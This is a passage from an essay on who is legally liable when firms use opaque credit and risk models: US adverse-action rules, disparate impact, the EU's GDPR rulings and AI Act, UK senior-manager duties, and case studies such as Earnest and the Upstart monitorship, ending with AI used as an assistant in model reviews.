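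| Alleged failure | Who usually answers | Role of opacity |
|---|---|---|
| No proper reasons for a decision | The firm that decided; in the EU sometimes the company that supplied the score | Close to a breach, because a firm can't give reasons it can't find |
| Unlawful result, such as discrimination | The firm that used the model, sometimes the supplier | Not a breach, but can remove a defence |
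| Inadequate controls | The firm; in Britain also a named executive; under the EU's AI Act also the developer | Can be evidence of the breach |
| False description of the model | Whoever made the statement | Neither a breach nor an excuse |

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending and entitles rejected applicants to know why they were turned down. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the act through Regulation B, which generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses credit must either state the specific principal reasons or explain the applicant's right to ask for them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant missed the minimum score or didn't meet internal policy.

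The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of this part of the regulation, requires lenders to give reasons that describe factors they actually scored. A lender can't omit a principal factor just because its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car. But it doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted, so a letter may just say "length of residence". A lender with a black-box model can therefore comply if it can reliably identify the main factors.

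The CFPB accepts several ways of choosing them. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. Suppose a scorecard has three factors and a pass mark of 98:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Time at address | 20 | 40 | 38 |
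| Late payments | 30 | 45 | 42 |
| Total | 60 | 120 | 100 |

This person's largest shortfall is on debt, at 25 points, when the comparison is with all applicants. It is on time at address, at 18 points, when the comparison is with applicants who barely passed, and debt then ranks last. Either ranking is acceptable, so even a scorecard that anyone can read doesn't produce a single correct list of reasons.

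A lender may use another method to identify its reasons if the results are substantially similar to those of the points-based calculation. A complex model doesn't assign points to each factor, so the lender needs a tool such as SHAP, whose results also depend on the comparison group. The FinRegLab study found that even good tools often disagree about the reasons. A lender might therefore struggle to prove that its reasons are similar to the results of a calculation it can't perform on its own model.

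A lender that has enough information to decide can't give "incomplete application" as the reason for refusal. The lender whose model treats a blank employer field as a sign of safety might correct the model so that a blank raises the predicted risk. Its refusal letters would then probably have to name employment as the factor. Asking for the employer's name before deciding would be simpler.

The lender is responsible for the letter even if a supplier's software chose the reasons. If a third party sends the letter, Regulation B protects the lender from that party's mistakes, but only if the lender gave it accurate information in time and has reasonable procedures to prevent violations. A lender that passes on wrong reasons doesn't meet the first condition, though it may be able to recover its losses from the supplier under their contract. Applicants can sue for their actual losses and for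 punitive damages of up to $10,000 each. In a class action, punitive damages can't exceed $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less.

### The withdrawn circulars on complex models

The CFPB used to spell out what these duties meant for AI. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) concluded that lenders could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the regulation's sample forms if the listed reasons differed from the real ones.

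Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2025), counts them among 67 documents withdrawn that day and advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", according to the official notice quoted in Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025).

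The duty to give reasons comes from ECOA and Regulation B, and neither makes an exception for complicated models. A lender still can't defend a vague letter by saying that nobody could work out the reasons. But a compliance officer no longer has a current official page to show a reluctant supplier.

### Disparate impact after July 2026

A lender can give accurate reasons for a decision that is still unlawful. Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected trait, while disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule harms one group more than others without enough justification. Disparate impact is especially relevant to opaque models because a claimant can show the harm from outcomes, without proving intent.

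Regulation B recognised disparate impact for almost 50 years. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, removed it from 21 July 2026. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits, which the CFPB reads as covering only intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but partly because that law's phrase "otherwise make unavailable" refers to the consequences of an action. The CFPB also says the old regulation relied solely on congressional committee reports. Opponents reply that the Supreme Court had used "on the basis of" to describe disparate impact in employment shortly before Congress passed ECOA, and that courts have consistently accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA.

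The Supreme Court hasn't decided the question for ECOA, and courts don't have to accept the CFPB's reading. Housing and fair-lending groups and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first lawsuit against the rule in May. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments are scheduled to run until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another lawsuit in October, according to a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

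Federal enforcement is unlikely for now. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the CFPB had already told Congress it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement. But the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, and some state laws recognise disparate impact too. ECOA also gives people five years to sue, so if a court rejected the CFPB's reading, lenders could be sued over decisions they make today. A lender could answer that ECOA protects anyone who followed an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later struck the rule down. That protection doesn't cover claims under state law.

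Where disparate impact does apply, the traditional test is whether the practice meets a legitimate business need, and whether the lender could reasonably meet that need as well in a less harmful way. The lender can largely establish business need with outcome evidence, by showing that its scores predict default. To show that there is no better alternative, someone has to test alternatives. Suppose that removing one field lowers a model's AUC from 0.80 to 0.799 and raises the approval rate for Black applicants from 70% of the rate for white applicants to 85%. A lender that kept the field would find that decision hard to justify.

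A lender can easily run this experiment if it can retrain its own model, but a lender that rents a finished model usually can't. It may then lose the defence because it lacks access, even if the model is simple.

Suppliers may also be liable for discrimination. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screens candidates, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

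### The Earnest settlement

Massachusetts combined several of these claims in a case against Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced the settlement on 10 July 2025 in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*. Its *Assurance of Discontinuance* contains the terms and allegations. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them because the parties settled.

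Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the cohort default rate, the average rate of loan defaults associated with a college. The office alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, an automatic rule also rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. The office says Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. It also says Earnest designed a later model at least partly to replicate decisions on the refinancing product, which the office considered arbitrary and unfair.

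The main discrimination claims arose from logic that a compliance officer could have read, so finding these problems did not require an explanation tool. The refinancing model was a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen, and the green-card rule was a simple threshold.

The opacity of Earnest's models did affect its refusal letters. Staff picked reasons from a drop-down menu that at various times lacked some of the education-related factors in the models. If the true reason wasn't on the menu, they chose another. Earnest later had a model generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out the reason for the credit model's decision "without insight as to why the model declined". The office alleged that Earnest broke the law by sending inaccurate or vague reasons, and did not treat the model's complexity as a separate offence.

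Earnest paid $2.5 million and agreed to test its models for fair lending every year, and again after events such as an update or a credible complaint from staff. It must keep an inventory of each model's training algorithm, training and test data, parameters, dates of use and test results. For every application, it must record the inputs, the prediction and how it used the prediction. An internal team oversees this work, and the company must report to the office annually for three years after an initial review. It may no longer use cohort default rates or school rankings.

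A reviewer with that inventory would have much of what white-box and outside-the-box access provide. The settlement also requires "methods to ensure the use of interpretable models for credit underwriting" and a way to check every reason in every refusal letter. The settlement doesn't define "interpretable", so it is unclear whether a complex model with a good explanation tool would qualify.

These terms bind only Earnest. The office alleged that Earnest violated state consumer protection law, partly by breaking ECOA. The CFPB's new rule weakens the disparate-impact part of that argument for later conduct, but it doesn't affect the separate allegation that the practices were unfair under state law.

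### Two European rulings on credit scores

In Europe, the duty to explain a decision comes mainly from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. A firm may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. The person is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

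SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that these rules did not apply to its scores because its customers made the decisions. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about them. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it worked, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the lender might have to explain a score it knew little about, while the agency that knew how the score was produced would not have to explain it.

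The SCHUFA ruling makes the supplier directly answerable for its score. It also weakens the defence that a person makes the final decision. If loan officers follow the score almost every time, the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions may still apply even though the officers sign off.

In February 2025, the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. It could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

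This is a counterfactual explanation, which a company can work out by querying the model, so the ruling doesn't require an interpretable model or public disclosure of the parameters. But the explanation has to be true. If a lender sets its tool to hide the option of leaving the employer field blank, it may no longer be describing the principles it applied.

A company that withholds information as a trade secret must still give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides what the person may see. The company owes the person an explanation even if its model is accurate, and breaching a person's rights under the GDPR can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

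### What authorities can inspect under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets outside authorities examine a model directly. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, but not those that detect financial fraud. AI in some regulated products, such as many medical devices, is also high-risk. Developers of these systems must keep technical documentation and make the systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output.

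Some high-risk systems need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. After that, market surveillance authorities supervise them. For a bank's credit model, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor.

| Who inspects | What they can see | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Notified body | Documentation; training, validation and test data | Relevant and necessary for its task |
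| Notified body | The trained model, including its parameters | Reasoned request, after other reasonable checks have proved insufficient |
| Market surveillance authority | Documentation; training, validation and test data | Relevant and necessary for its task |
| Market surveillance authority | Source code | Reasoned request; needed to assess compliance, after checks of data and documents have proved insufficient |
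| European Commission | General-purpose models, through queries or other technical means, including source code | Documents are insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |

The clause on trained models won't help with most credit models, because their developers assess compliance themselves, without a notified body. The supervisor can demand source code, but the code for a machine-learning model may show only how the developer trained it. Whether "source code" includes the parameters is open to argument, though general product safety law gives authorities some further powers over software. For the lender's model, the training data would be more useful because it contains the 10,000 blank employer fields.

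The bank's own reviewers have none of these powers. A bank that buys a high-risk system receives instructions for use and must get anything more through its contract.

In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The effect on each power differs:

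- **Notified bodies.** Their access to data and trained models will matter mostly from August 2028, when the duties for regulated products begin.
- **Market surveillance authorities.** Their inspection powers are in a separate part of the Act, which has a general start date of August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, so a supervisor will probably have little to enforce against a credit model before December 2027.
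- **The right to an explanation.** People can ask the firm that used a high-risk system what part it played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. This right is also outside the list of postponed duties, but seems to depend on the same classification. The GDPR rights already apply.
- **The Commission.** Its powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026, and the postponement of the high-risk duties doesn't affect them.

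A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin will generally be subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep an old credit model outside the new rules for years by leaving its design largely unchanged, though supervisors could still question it under banking law.

### Senior managers in Britain

In Britain, regulators can hold an individual responsible as well as the firm. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager of a bank has a written statement of responsibilities. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles, a firm should also name a senior manager with overall responsibility for its model risk framework.

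If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, a regulator can penalise the manager for not taking the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. The regulator has to prove this failure. A manager isn't liable just because a model was wrong, and doesn't have to be able to read its code.

The case of Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB Bank, shows what regulators may consider unreasonable. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform run by a supplier in the same banking group, and many of them could not use their accounts. The PRA fined Abarca £81,620 in 2023. It found that he had not ensured the bank properly assessed the supplier's ability to run the platform, and had relied on the supplier's assurances without enough challenge. A manager who relies on a supplier's summary to approve a rented model takes a similar risk, although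 the TSB case did not involve an AI model.

A manager who can't get an explanation from the supplier can still take reasonable steps, such as ordering independent tests, limiting the model to low-stakes cases or delaying the launch. The model's opacity counts against a manager who knew about it and took none of these steps.

In the United States, a gap in validation is not in itself a breach, because the Federal Reserve's guidance, SR 26-2, sets no enforceable standards.

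### False statements about a model

A firm can also be liable for describing its model falsely to customers, investors or regulators, even if the model works well. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle allegations by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that they had made false claims about their use of AI. Under the AI Act, a company that gives authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover.

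Ignorance is a weak excuse here because the firm chose to make the statement. A firm can easily check "Race is not an input to our model" against a list of inputs, but "Our model does not discriminate" is a much broader claim that requires testing outcomes and proxies. Massachusetts made a related argument against Earnest, that customers who saw it advertise its technology could reasonably expect it to have adequate fair-lending policies.

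Even without access to the model, compliance officers can reduce this risk by comparing the firm's advertisements and answers to regulators with the validation report. A claim that isn't in the report should be backed by other evidence or removed.

### Does a black-box model always create liability?

A firm does not always need to be able to explain its model. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to forecast how much cash to load into its ATMs. Nobody has a right to an explanation of the forecast, and the bank can compare it with actual withdrawals every day. Reviewers can approve the model if its forecasts have proved accurate and the bank has a plan for days when they fail.

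A model that ranks transactions for fraud investigators requires more evidence, such as a check that it doesn't flag some groups of customers unfairly, but much of that evidence also comes from outcomes. A lender facing a disparate-impact claim can likewise start with its approval rates. If those rates show no disparity, the lender may not need to explain the model.

Outcome evidence isn't enough when the law requires a firm to explain how it reached a particular decision. A lender whose credit model predicts defaults almost perfectly and approves men and women at equal rates would still violate Regulation B if it gave a rejected applicant the wrong reasons. Equal approval rates also don't prove that the model ignores sex, because it could use sex as an input in a way that hurts some women and helps others while the overall rates stay equal. A reviewer would have to check the inputs and,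 ideally, change the recorded sex to see whether individual scores change.

An interpretable model makes this evidence easier to produce, but it doesn't protect a firm that fails to act on what the model reveals. Earnest's scorecard was readable, and it still led to an allegation of discrimination.

### How a signed approval can help or hurt the firm

A signed approval can later be used as evidence for or against the firm. It helps the firm if it records what reviewers tested, which alternatives they considered and why they accepted the remaining risk. In Britain, such a record can show that a senior manager took reasonable steps. In a disparate-impact case, it can show that the lender looked for a less discriminatory model before choosing the one it used.

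The same file can also prove that the firm knew about a fault. The lender's file records the validator's doubt about the blank employer fields and the six-month deadline for resolving it. If the developer reports in the fourth month that the blanks came from a short form for existing customers, and the lender corrects the model, the file shows that the control worked. If nobody has replied a year later, the file shows that the lender knew of the problem and ignored its own deadline. Massachusetts alleged throughout its case that Earnest "knew or should have known" that its practices were unfair.

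A policy that nobody follows can be just as damaging. Earnest's policy required its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met the company's fair-lending standards, but the office alleges that the officer never received any.

Firms may be tempted to write less down. ECOA gives lenders some protection for tests they run on themselves, but only for tests that create new information, such as sending people to pose as applicants. A statistical analysis of existing loan files doesn't qualify, though legal privilege may protect work done for the firm's lawyers. Avoiding tests is no safer, because failure to test was among the allegations against Earnest.

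A compliance officer who signs a form that says "model logic reviewed" after reading only a one-page summary is making a false statement, which misleads the committee and perhaps later a regulator. The officer would be safer signing a statement that they read the summary and that specifies whether anyone else examined the code.

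## Whether machine-learning engineers should join risk reviews

A compliance officer can disclose having read only a one-page summary, but the committee then needs to know whether anyone else examined the model. One proposal is to include a machine-learning engineer in every important review, someone who builds and runs models for a living and can read the code, rerun the training and query the finished model. Large banks already employ validators with some of these skills, so the proposal would change more at firms whose validators trained in traditional statistics or whose compliance staff have no technical colleague to ask.

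### Five ways to staff a review

A firm can hire engineers into its risk function, borrow them from other product teams, share a pool of specialists, pay outside experts, or place risk staff in development teams. Each arrangement tends to have different strengths:

| Arrangement | Skill | Independence | Authority | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers employed by the risk function | Good, but can date if they stop building models | Strong, with a separate manager and bonus | Strong if the head of risk backs them | Full salaries, however few models there are |
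| Engineers lent by other product teams | Current, and they know the firm's systems | Weaker, because they may review someone who will later review them | Depends on risk staff adopting their findings | Little cash, but their own projects wait |
| Shared specialist pool | Deep on methods, thinner on each business | Fairly strong if no product team funds it | Weak unless policy lets the pool block a model | Spread across users |
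| Outside experts | Often the deepest, but they have to learn the data | No ties to colleagues, but the firm pays them and may rehire them | Whatever the contract gives them | High per review, nothing in between |
| Risk staff in development teams | Good on risk, often limited on code | Weakens as they help to shape the model | Early influence, if developers listen | Their time throughout development |

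In *Beyond Explainability*, Burt, Shirrell and colleagues recommend borrowing data scientists from other projects to validate a model alongside legal staff. They think it critical that these validators also keep building models, so that expertise spreads through the firm. They would also have senior committees design and audit the review process instead of approving each model, which would give the borrowed validators even more responsibility. Burt worked for Immuta, a company that sells data-management software.

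The case for placing risk staff in development teams is mostly about speed. *Derisking AI by design* (Aristi Baquero, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2020) notes that a traditional validation takes six to twelve weeks after development ends, while a bank may retrain a fraud model every week. A serious fault found that late can also send the team back through a full development cycle. McKinsey partners wrote the paper, and the consultancy earns money from advice of this kind. But some bankers agree. *Model Risk Management and the AI Effect* (Heires, 2021) quotes Jacob Kosoff, then head of model validation at Regions Bank in Alabama, who wanted his staff to be "effective advisers early on in the development stage".

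Early involvement would have helped the lender whose model treats a blank employer field as a sign of safety. A risk officer could have prevented the fault by calling to ask why 5% of the fields were blank before anyone trained a model. But McKinsey also wants risk managers to rely more on developers' own tests, and the lender's developer never thought to test the blanks. I would still require a later independent test when risk officers give early advice.

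US regulators leave the choice to the bank because SR 26-2 ties the quality of validation to its rigour, not to the organisation chart. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies add that technical knowledge and modelling expertise make meaningful critique possible, and that a bank using outside help should oversee the work and integrate it with its own. Their emphasis on rigour seems right for finding faults, since an engineer in any of the five positions could discover the short form by tracing the blank fields. The engineer's place in the organisation matters more afterwards, when someone has to delay the launch.

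### A technical review of the lender's model

Suppose the lender gives an engineer two weeks with the model before launch, along with the code, the raw loan records and permission to question staff.

The engineer first retrains the model from the raw records, because the developer's cleaned file may have lost clues about where the blanks came from. The engineer then compares the retrained model's scores with those of the version awaiting approval. If the scores match, the code, data and model belong together. If they don't, the engineer has to find out which version the lender plans to use before testing anything else.

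The engineer traces each field back to the form where a customer or employee entered it. The training file doesn't record who received the short form, but the lender's application system may store a form version for each loan. If it does, the engineer can match the two sets of records and see that 9,000 of the 10,000 blanks come from one version. The product team then explains that only pre-screened customers received that version. If the system doesn't store the version, the engineer has to ask the product team first, then look for an old mailing list that identifies those customers.

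For each of the model's 40 fields, the engineer also lists the number of blanks, the default rates with and without an entry, and what the code does with a blank. The code might treat blanks as a separate category, fill in an average or drop the record. The employer field is blank in 10,000 records, which have a default rate of 2.1%, compared with 5% for records with an entry.

The engineer tests all 780 pairs of fields for interactions on 1,000 applications, with four combinations per pair, which requires about 3.1 million scores. A model that scores 10,000 applications a second produces them in about five minutes. The employer and debt fields stand out because debt stops affecting the score when the employer field is blank.

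The engineer can now use the form version to test the suspect group. If the model predicts a 2.1% default rate for everyone with a blank field, the historical records give these results:

| Borrowers with a blank employer field | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-screened customers | 9,000 | 189 | 90 |
| Ordinary applicants | 1,000 | 21 | 120 |
| Both groups | 10,000 | 210 | 210 |

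The model looks perfectly calibrated in the bottom row, so a validator without the form version would have concluded that it was well calibrated. The gap for ordinary applicants is more than 20 standard errors. The engineer found this fault in old records, whereas the lender's back-test exposed it only through a pilot with real borrowers.

Finally, the engineer writes conditions for approval. The committee's original condition, that the developer look into missing values within six months, let the launch go ahead and didn't define success. Better conditions would require the lender to add a "not employed" option to the website, make the question compulsory, retrain the model without the short-form customers and repeat the test on ordinary applicants before launch. The lender's release software could block the installation of any model that has no passing result on file. That would prevent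 a repeat of what happened at JPMorgan Chase, where reviewers set conditions and nobody checked them.

A trained compliance officer could do part of this work alone:

| Step | Compliance officer | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the result | Ask who reproduced it and see the comparison | Retrain the model and compare scores |
| Trace the data | Compare application forms and question staff | Match records from different systems |
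| List missing values | Request the list and query odd rows | Produce the list and read the code that handles blanks |
| Probe interactions | Try a few cases on a test screen | Search every pair |
| Test the suspect group | Suggest groups worth testing | Extract the records and calculate the gap |
| Write conditions | Set legal limits, owners and deadlines | Specify the tests and automatic blocks |

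The officer could have found this fault by asking the product team one good question, so firms that can't afford an engineer should at least train officers to ask about missing data. An engineer can check more, though, because a script examines the other 39 fields as carefully as the one someone thought to ask about.

The engineer can also miss legal problems. The corrected model will probably give worse scores to people with no job. US credit law protects applicants whose income comes from public assistance, and many of them have no employer to name. An engineer may notice only that the model has become more accurate and miss the possible discrimination claim, or the need to name employment as a reason in the refusal letter, both of which a compliance officer would see. Skill with code also doesn't help anyone decide how much profit the lender should give up to treat these applicants fairly.

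### The Upstart monitorship

The best-documented review by a team of lawyers and technical specialists examined a machine-learning model used by Upstart, a US lending platform. The model predicts default and early repayment from credit records and other data, including applicants' education. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns that using education data could disadvantage Black borrowers and other borrowers of colour. Upstart denied wrongdoing but agreed to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, monitor the model.

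The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) dealt with several threats to the monitor's independence. Upstart paid up to $1.75 million for the work, but the fee could not depend on the findings. Upstart could not dismiss the monitor without good cause, and the monitor had final say over its reports. But the monitor could not publish Upstart's specific test results, and Upstart could withhold source code and other technical secrets unless the monitor judged them reasonably necessary. The two groups promised not to sue under the lending discrimination laws during the agreement. If Upstart refused a recommendation, they could sue but could not force it to comply.

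Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) explains that the law firm hired Sentrana, a machine-learning company, and Bernard Siskin, a statistician who specialises in discrimination, to help with the technical work. The team searched for alternatives on a close copy of the model, then had promising versions retrained inside Upstart's own systems to confirm the results. For part of the work, the reviewers saw generic labels instead of the variables' real names. This made it harder to notice a suspicious variable by common sense, as a reviewer might with "employer blank".

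The team found no evidence that any single variable acted as a close stand-in for race, national origin, sex or age, but it could not check whether combinations of variables formed inside the model did. It found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants' rate, which under its method triggered a search for a less discriminatory model. The team repeatedly retrained the model, trying many subsets of the variables and adjusting the training settings.

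Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) compares two of the resulting alternatives with the existing model. The error figures use Upstart's own measure, where lower is better.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Rose to at least 90% |
| Loans accepted by customers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
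| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit figures are based on the assumption that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which the monitor knew to be false. Nobody could properly test that assumption because there are no repayment records for applicants Upstart rejected.

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete. The third report came out 21 months after the agreement. A reviewer with good access can still finish too late if the developer keeps releasing new versions.

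### The dispute over alternative models

The monitor then recommended that Upstart apply the same standard to future models, but the two sides could not agree on how much accuracy an alternative model may lose. Upstart measures its model's error on several batches of loans and takes the average. The monitor calculated that this average had a standard error of 10 points, and proposed accepting any fairer model whose average error was within 10 points of the existing model's. Upstart instead compares the two models batch by batch and checks whether one is consistently better.

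An invented example shows how these methods can conflict. Suppose the two models have these errors on five batches:

| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 480 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 520 | 500 |
| Alternative | 484 | 495 | 505 | 515 | 526 | 505 |
| Difference | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The existing model's average has a standard error of about 7 points, so the alternative passes the monitor's test. But the alternative is worse on every batch, and the average difference is about 16 times its own standard error, so it fails Upstart's test. Both calculations are correct. Upstart's test shows that the loss of accuracy is real, while the monitor's is meant to determine whether the loss is large enough to matter.

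Upstart has the better statistical argument. Some batches are harder to predict for both models, and a batch-by-batch comparison removes that shared variation. The monitor's limit also depends on how much testing the company does, which shouldn't change how much accuracy a business can tolerate losing. With 15 batches instead of five, the limit would shrink to about 5 points, though the monitor considered that figure too narrow.

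The monitor has the better practical argument. In Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor warned that under a rule of strict equality, even an elaborate search for alternatives could become "window-dressing". Developers tune the existing model to do well on the company's chosen measure, so almost any fairer alternative will look slightly worse on it. In an experiment with a simplified model, an alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on later loans, though the result is weakened because information from the later loans had influenced the choice of variables.

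More engineering skill wouldn't have resolved this, because the sides disagreed about what the law requires and what a business can reasonably give up. A lender could avoid the problem by setting the acceptable loss in performance before anyone runs the search. According to the monitor, some lenders use the drop that would make them rebuild a model anyway. A lender that wouldn't rebuild a model over a 5% drop would find it hard to argue that the same drop rules out a fairer model.

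Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including stronger tests before each update and tighter limits on variables that could reveal an applicant's age. It rejected the monitor's accuracy standard, saying it would unacceptably compromise its models, and offered its own method for finding fairer ones, which the monitor did not validate. The monitor's work ended in March 2024 with the dispute unresolved. In July 2026, federal credit regulations stopped recognising the disparate-impact claims behind the dispute, although some other laws still do.

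Relman Colfax also reported that the safeguards protecting Upstart's secrets made testing significantly more laborious than it would have been inside the company or for a regulator. A bank wouldn't need most of those safeguards for its own engineer, which is a point in favour of internal reviewers.

### The pymetrics audit

Pymetrics, a hiring company, screened job applicants by how they played computer games. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson et al., 2021) describes an audit by researchers at Northeastern University, who were given the company's source code, documentation and data. They found that the company's software correctly tested each hiring model before release for large differences in selection rates between groups, using the traditional ratio of 0.8.

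With the source code, the researchers could confirm that the safeguard worked as the company described, which an outsider sending in test applicants could not easily have done. But the audit did not establish whether the games predicted success at work, so a firm deciding whether to buy the tool would have needed other evidence. Pymetrics paid for the audit, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper.

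### Evidence that engineers improve reviews

Neither case shows how much the technical specialists added, because no team of lawyers or compliance officers reviewed the same model without them. Lawyers alone probably could not have retrained Upstart's model on thousands of combinations of variables. But measuring approval rates, as the monitor did, took far less expertise, and a compliance officer with the right data could have asked an analyst to do it.

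Aristi Baquero and colleagues describe a food manufacturer that had outsiders review a model for forecasting demand. The reviewers found that one of the inputs contained the actual demand the model was supposed to predict. Without that input, the model's forecasts were worse than the ones the company already got from human experts. A technical reviewer should catch this kind of fault, but the example is an anecdote about an unnamed company from a consultancy that sells such services.

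Technical skill doesn't guarantee a good review. JPMorgan's specialists saw flaws in their bank's risk model and approved it anyway, and the AI investigators in AuditBench often failed to use evidence they already had.

A bank could test this by planting a different fault in each of 20 copies of old models, then giving ten to reviewers with an engineer and ten to reviewers without one. If the first group caught eight faults and the second caught three, the result would suggest that engineers help but would not prove it, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. The bank should also record how long each team took and how many false alarms it raised.

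### Objections to using engineers

Engineers may go easy on colleagues, particularly if their teams borrow reviewers from one another. An engineer who blocks a colleague's launch in March may need that colleague's approval in June. The firm can reduce this pressure by choosing a reviewer from a different reporting line and having the risk function assess their reviews. It could also copy the Upstart agreement, under which the reviewer's pay didn't depend on the findings and the reviewer controlled the final report. These measures don't remove loyalty to colleagues, so a bank should probably use its own risk staff or outsiders to review its most important models.

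Engineers sometimes review their own designs without realising it. Suppose the lender's engineer never worked on the default model but wrote the shared software that every team uses to clean its data, including the code that turns blanks into a category. The engineer is unlikely to question that choice. The firm should check who wrote the shared components as well as who built the model. The same conflict arises when a risk officer advises a development team for months and then validates the result, so different people should give the advice and run the final test.

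Small firms have a stronger objection. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year and reviews twelve models, each review costs $25,000, but a lender with two models would pay $150,000 for each. It would do better to have its own staff trace the data first, then hire an outsider for ten days at, say, $2,000 a day. Missing a fault can cost far more than a review. In the lender's pilot, the model predicted that 3% of the borrowers with a blank employer field would default, and 12% did. On 2,000 such loans, that would mean 180 more defaults than predicted, costing $900,000 at a loss of $5,000 each. But for a model that decides few loans, even ten days may be hard to justify, and a well-designed limit on its use might be better value.

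Perhaps the most difficult problem is that the committee may defer to the engineer. Members who used to question a compliance officer's summary may stop asking once an engineer says the model is fine. They may then rely on the engineer's approval for matters the engineer never examined, such as whether the law permits an input. To prevent this, the compliance officer can write an opinion before seeing the engineer's conclusion, and the engineer can list what they did not test. Committee members can also ask which result would have led the engineer to reject the model. If the engineer can't name one, the committee should be less confident, whatever the engineer's qualifications.

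### AI systems as reviewing assistants

A firm that can't hire enough engineers can already use AI for a useful part of the technical work. In Liu and Yang's 2026 study of medical models, an AI auditor found nearly all the planted flaws using only queries. At the lender, a similar assistant could explain the code that handles blanks, write the script that tests all 780 pairs of fields, and rerun it whenever the developer changes the model. A compliance officer could also ask it basic questions without waiting for an engineer.

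Someone still has to check the answers, because the same auditor raised many false or trivial alarms. It listed an average of 17 problems for models with no planted flaw, and checking them at ten minutes each would take a reviewer almost three hours. An engineer can write a program to recheck most of the findings, but a compliance officer working alone may have to accept all 17 or dismiss them all, and either would be a mistake. For now, the evidence better supports using AI to save an engineer's time than to replace the engineer. That evidence comes from small medical models, however, so a bank should test an assistant on planted faults in its own models before relying on it.

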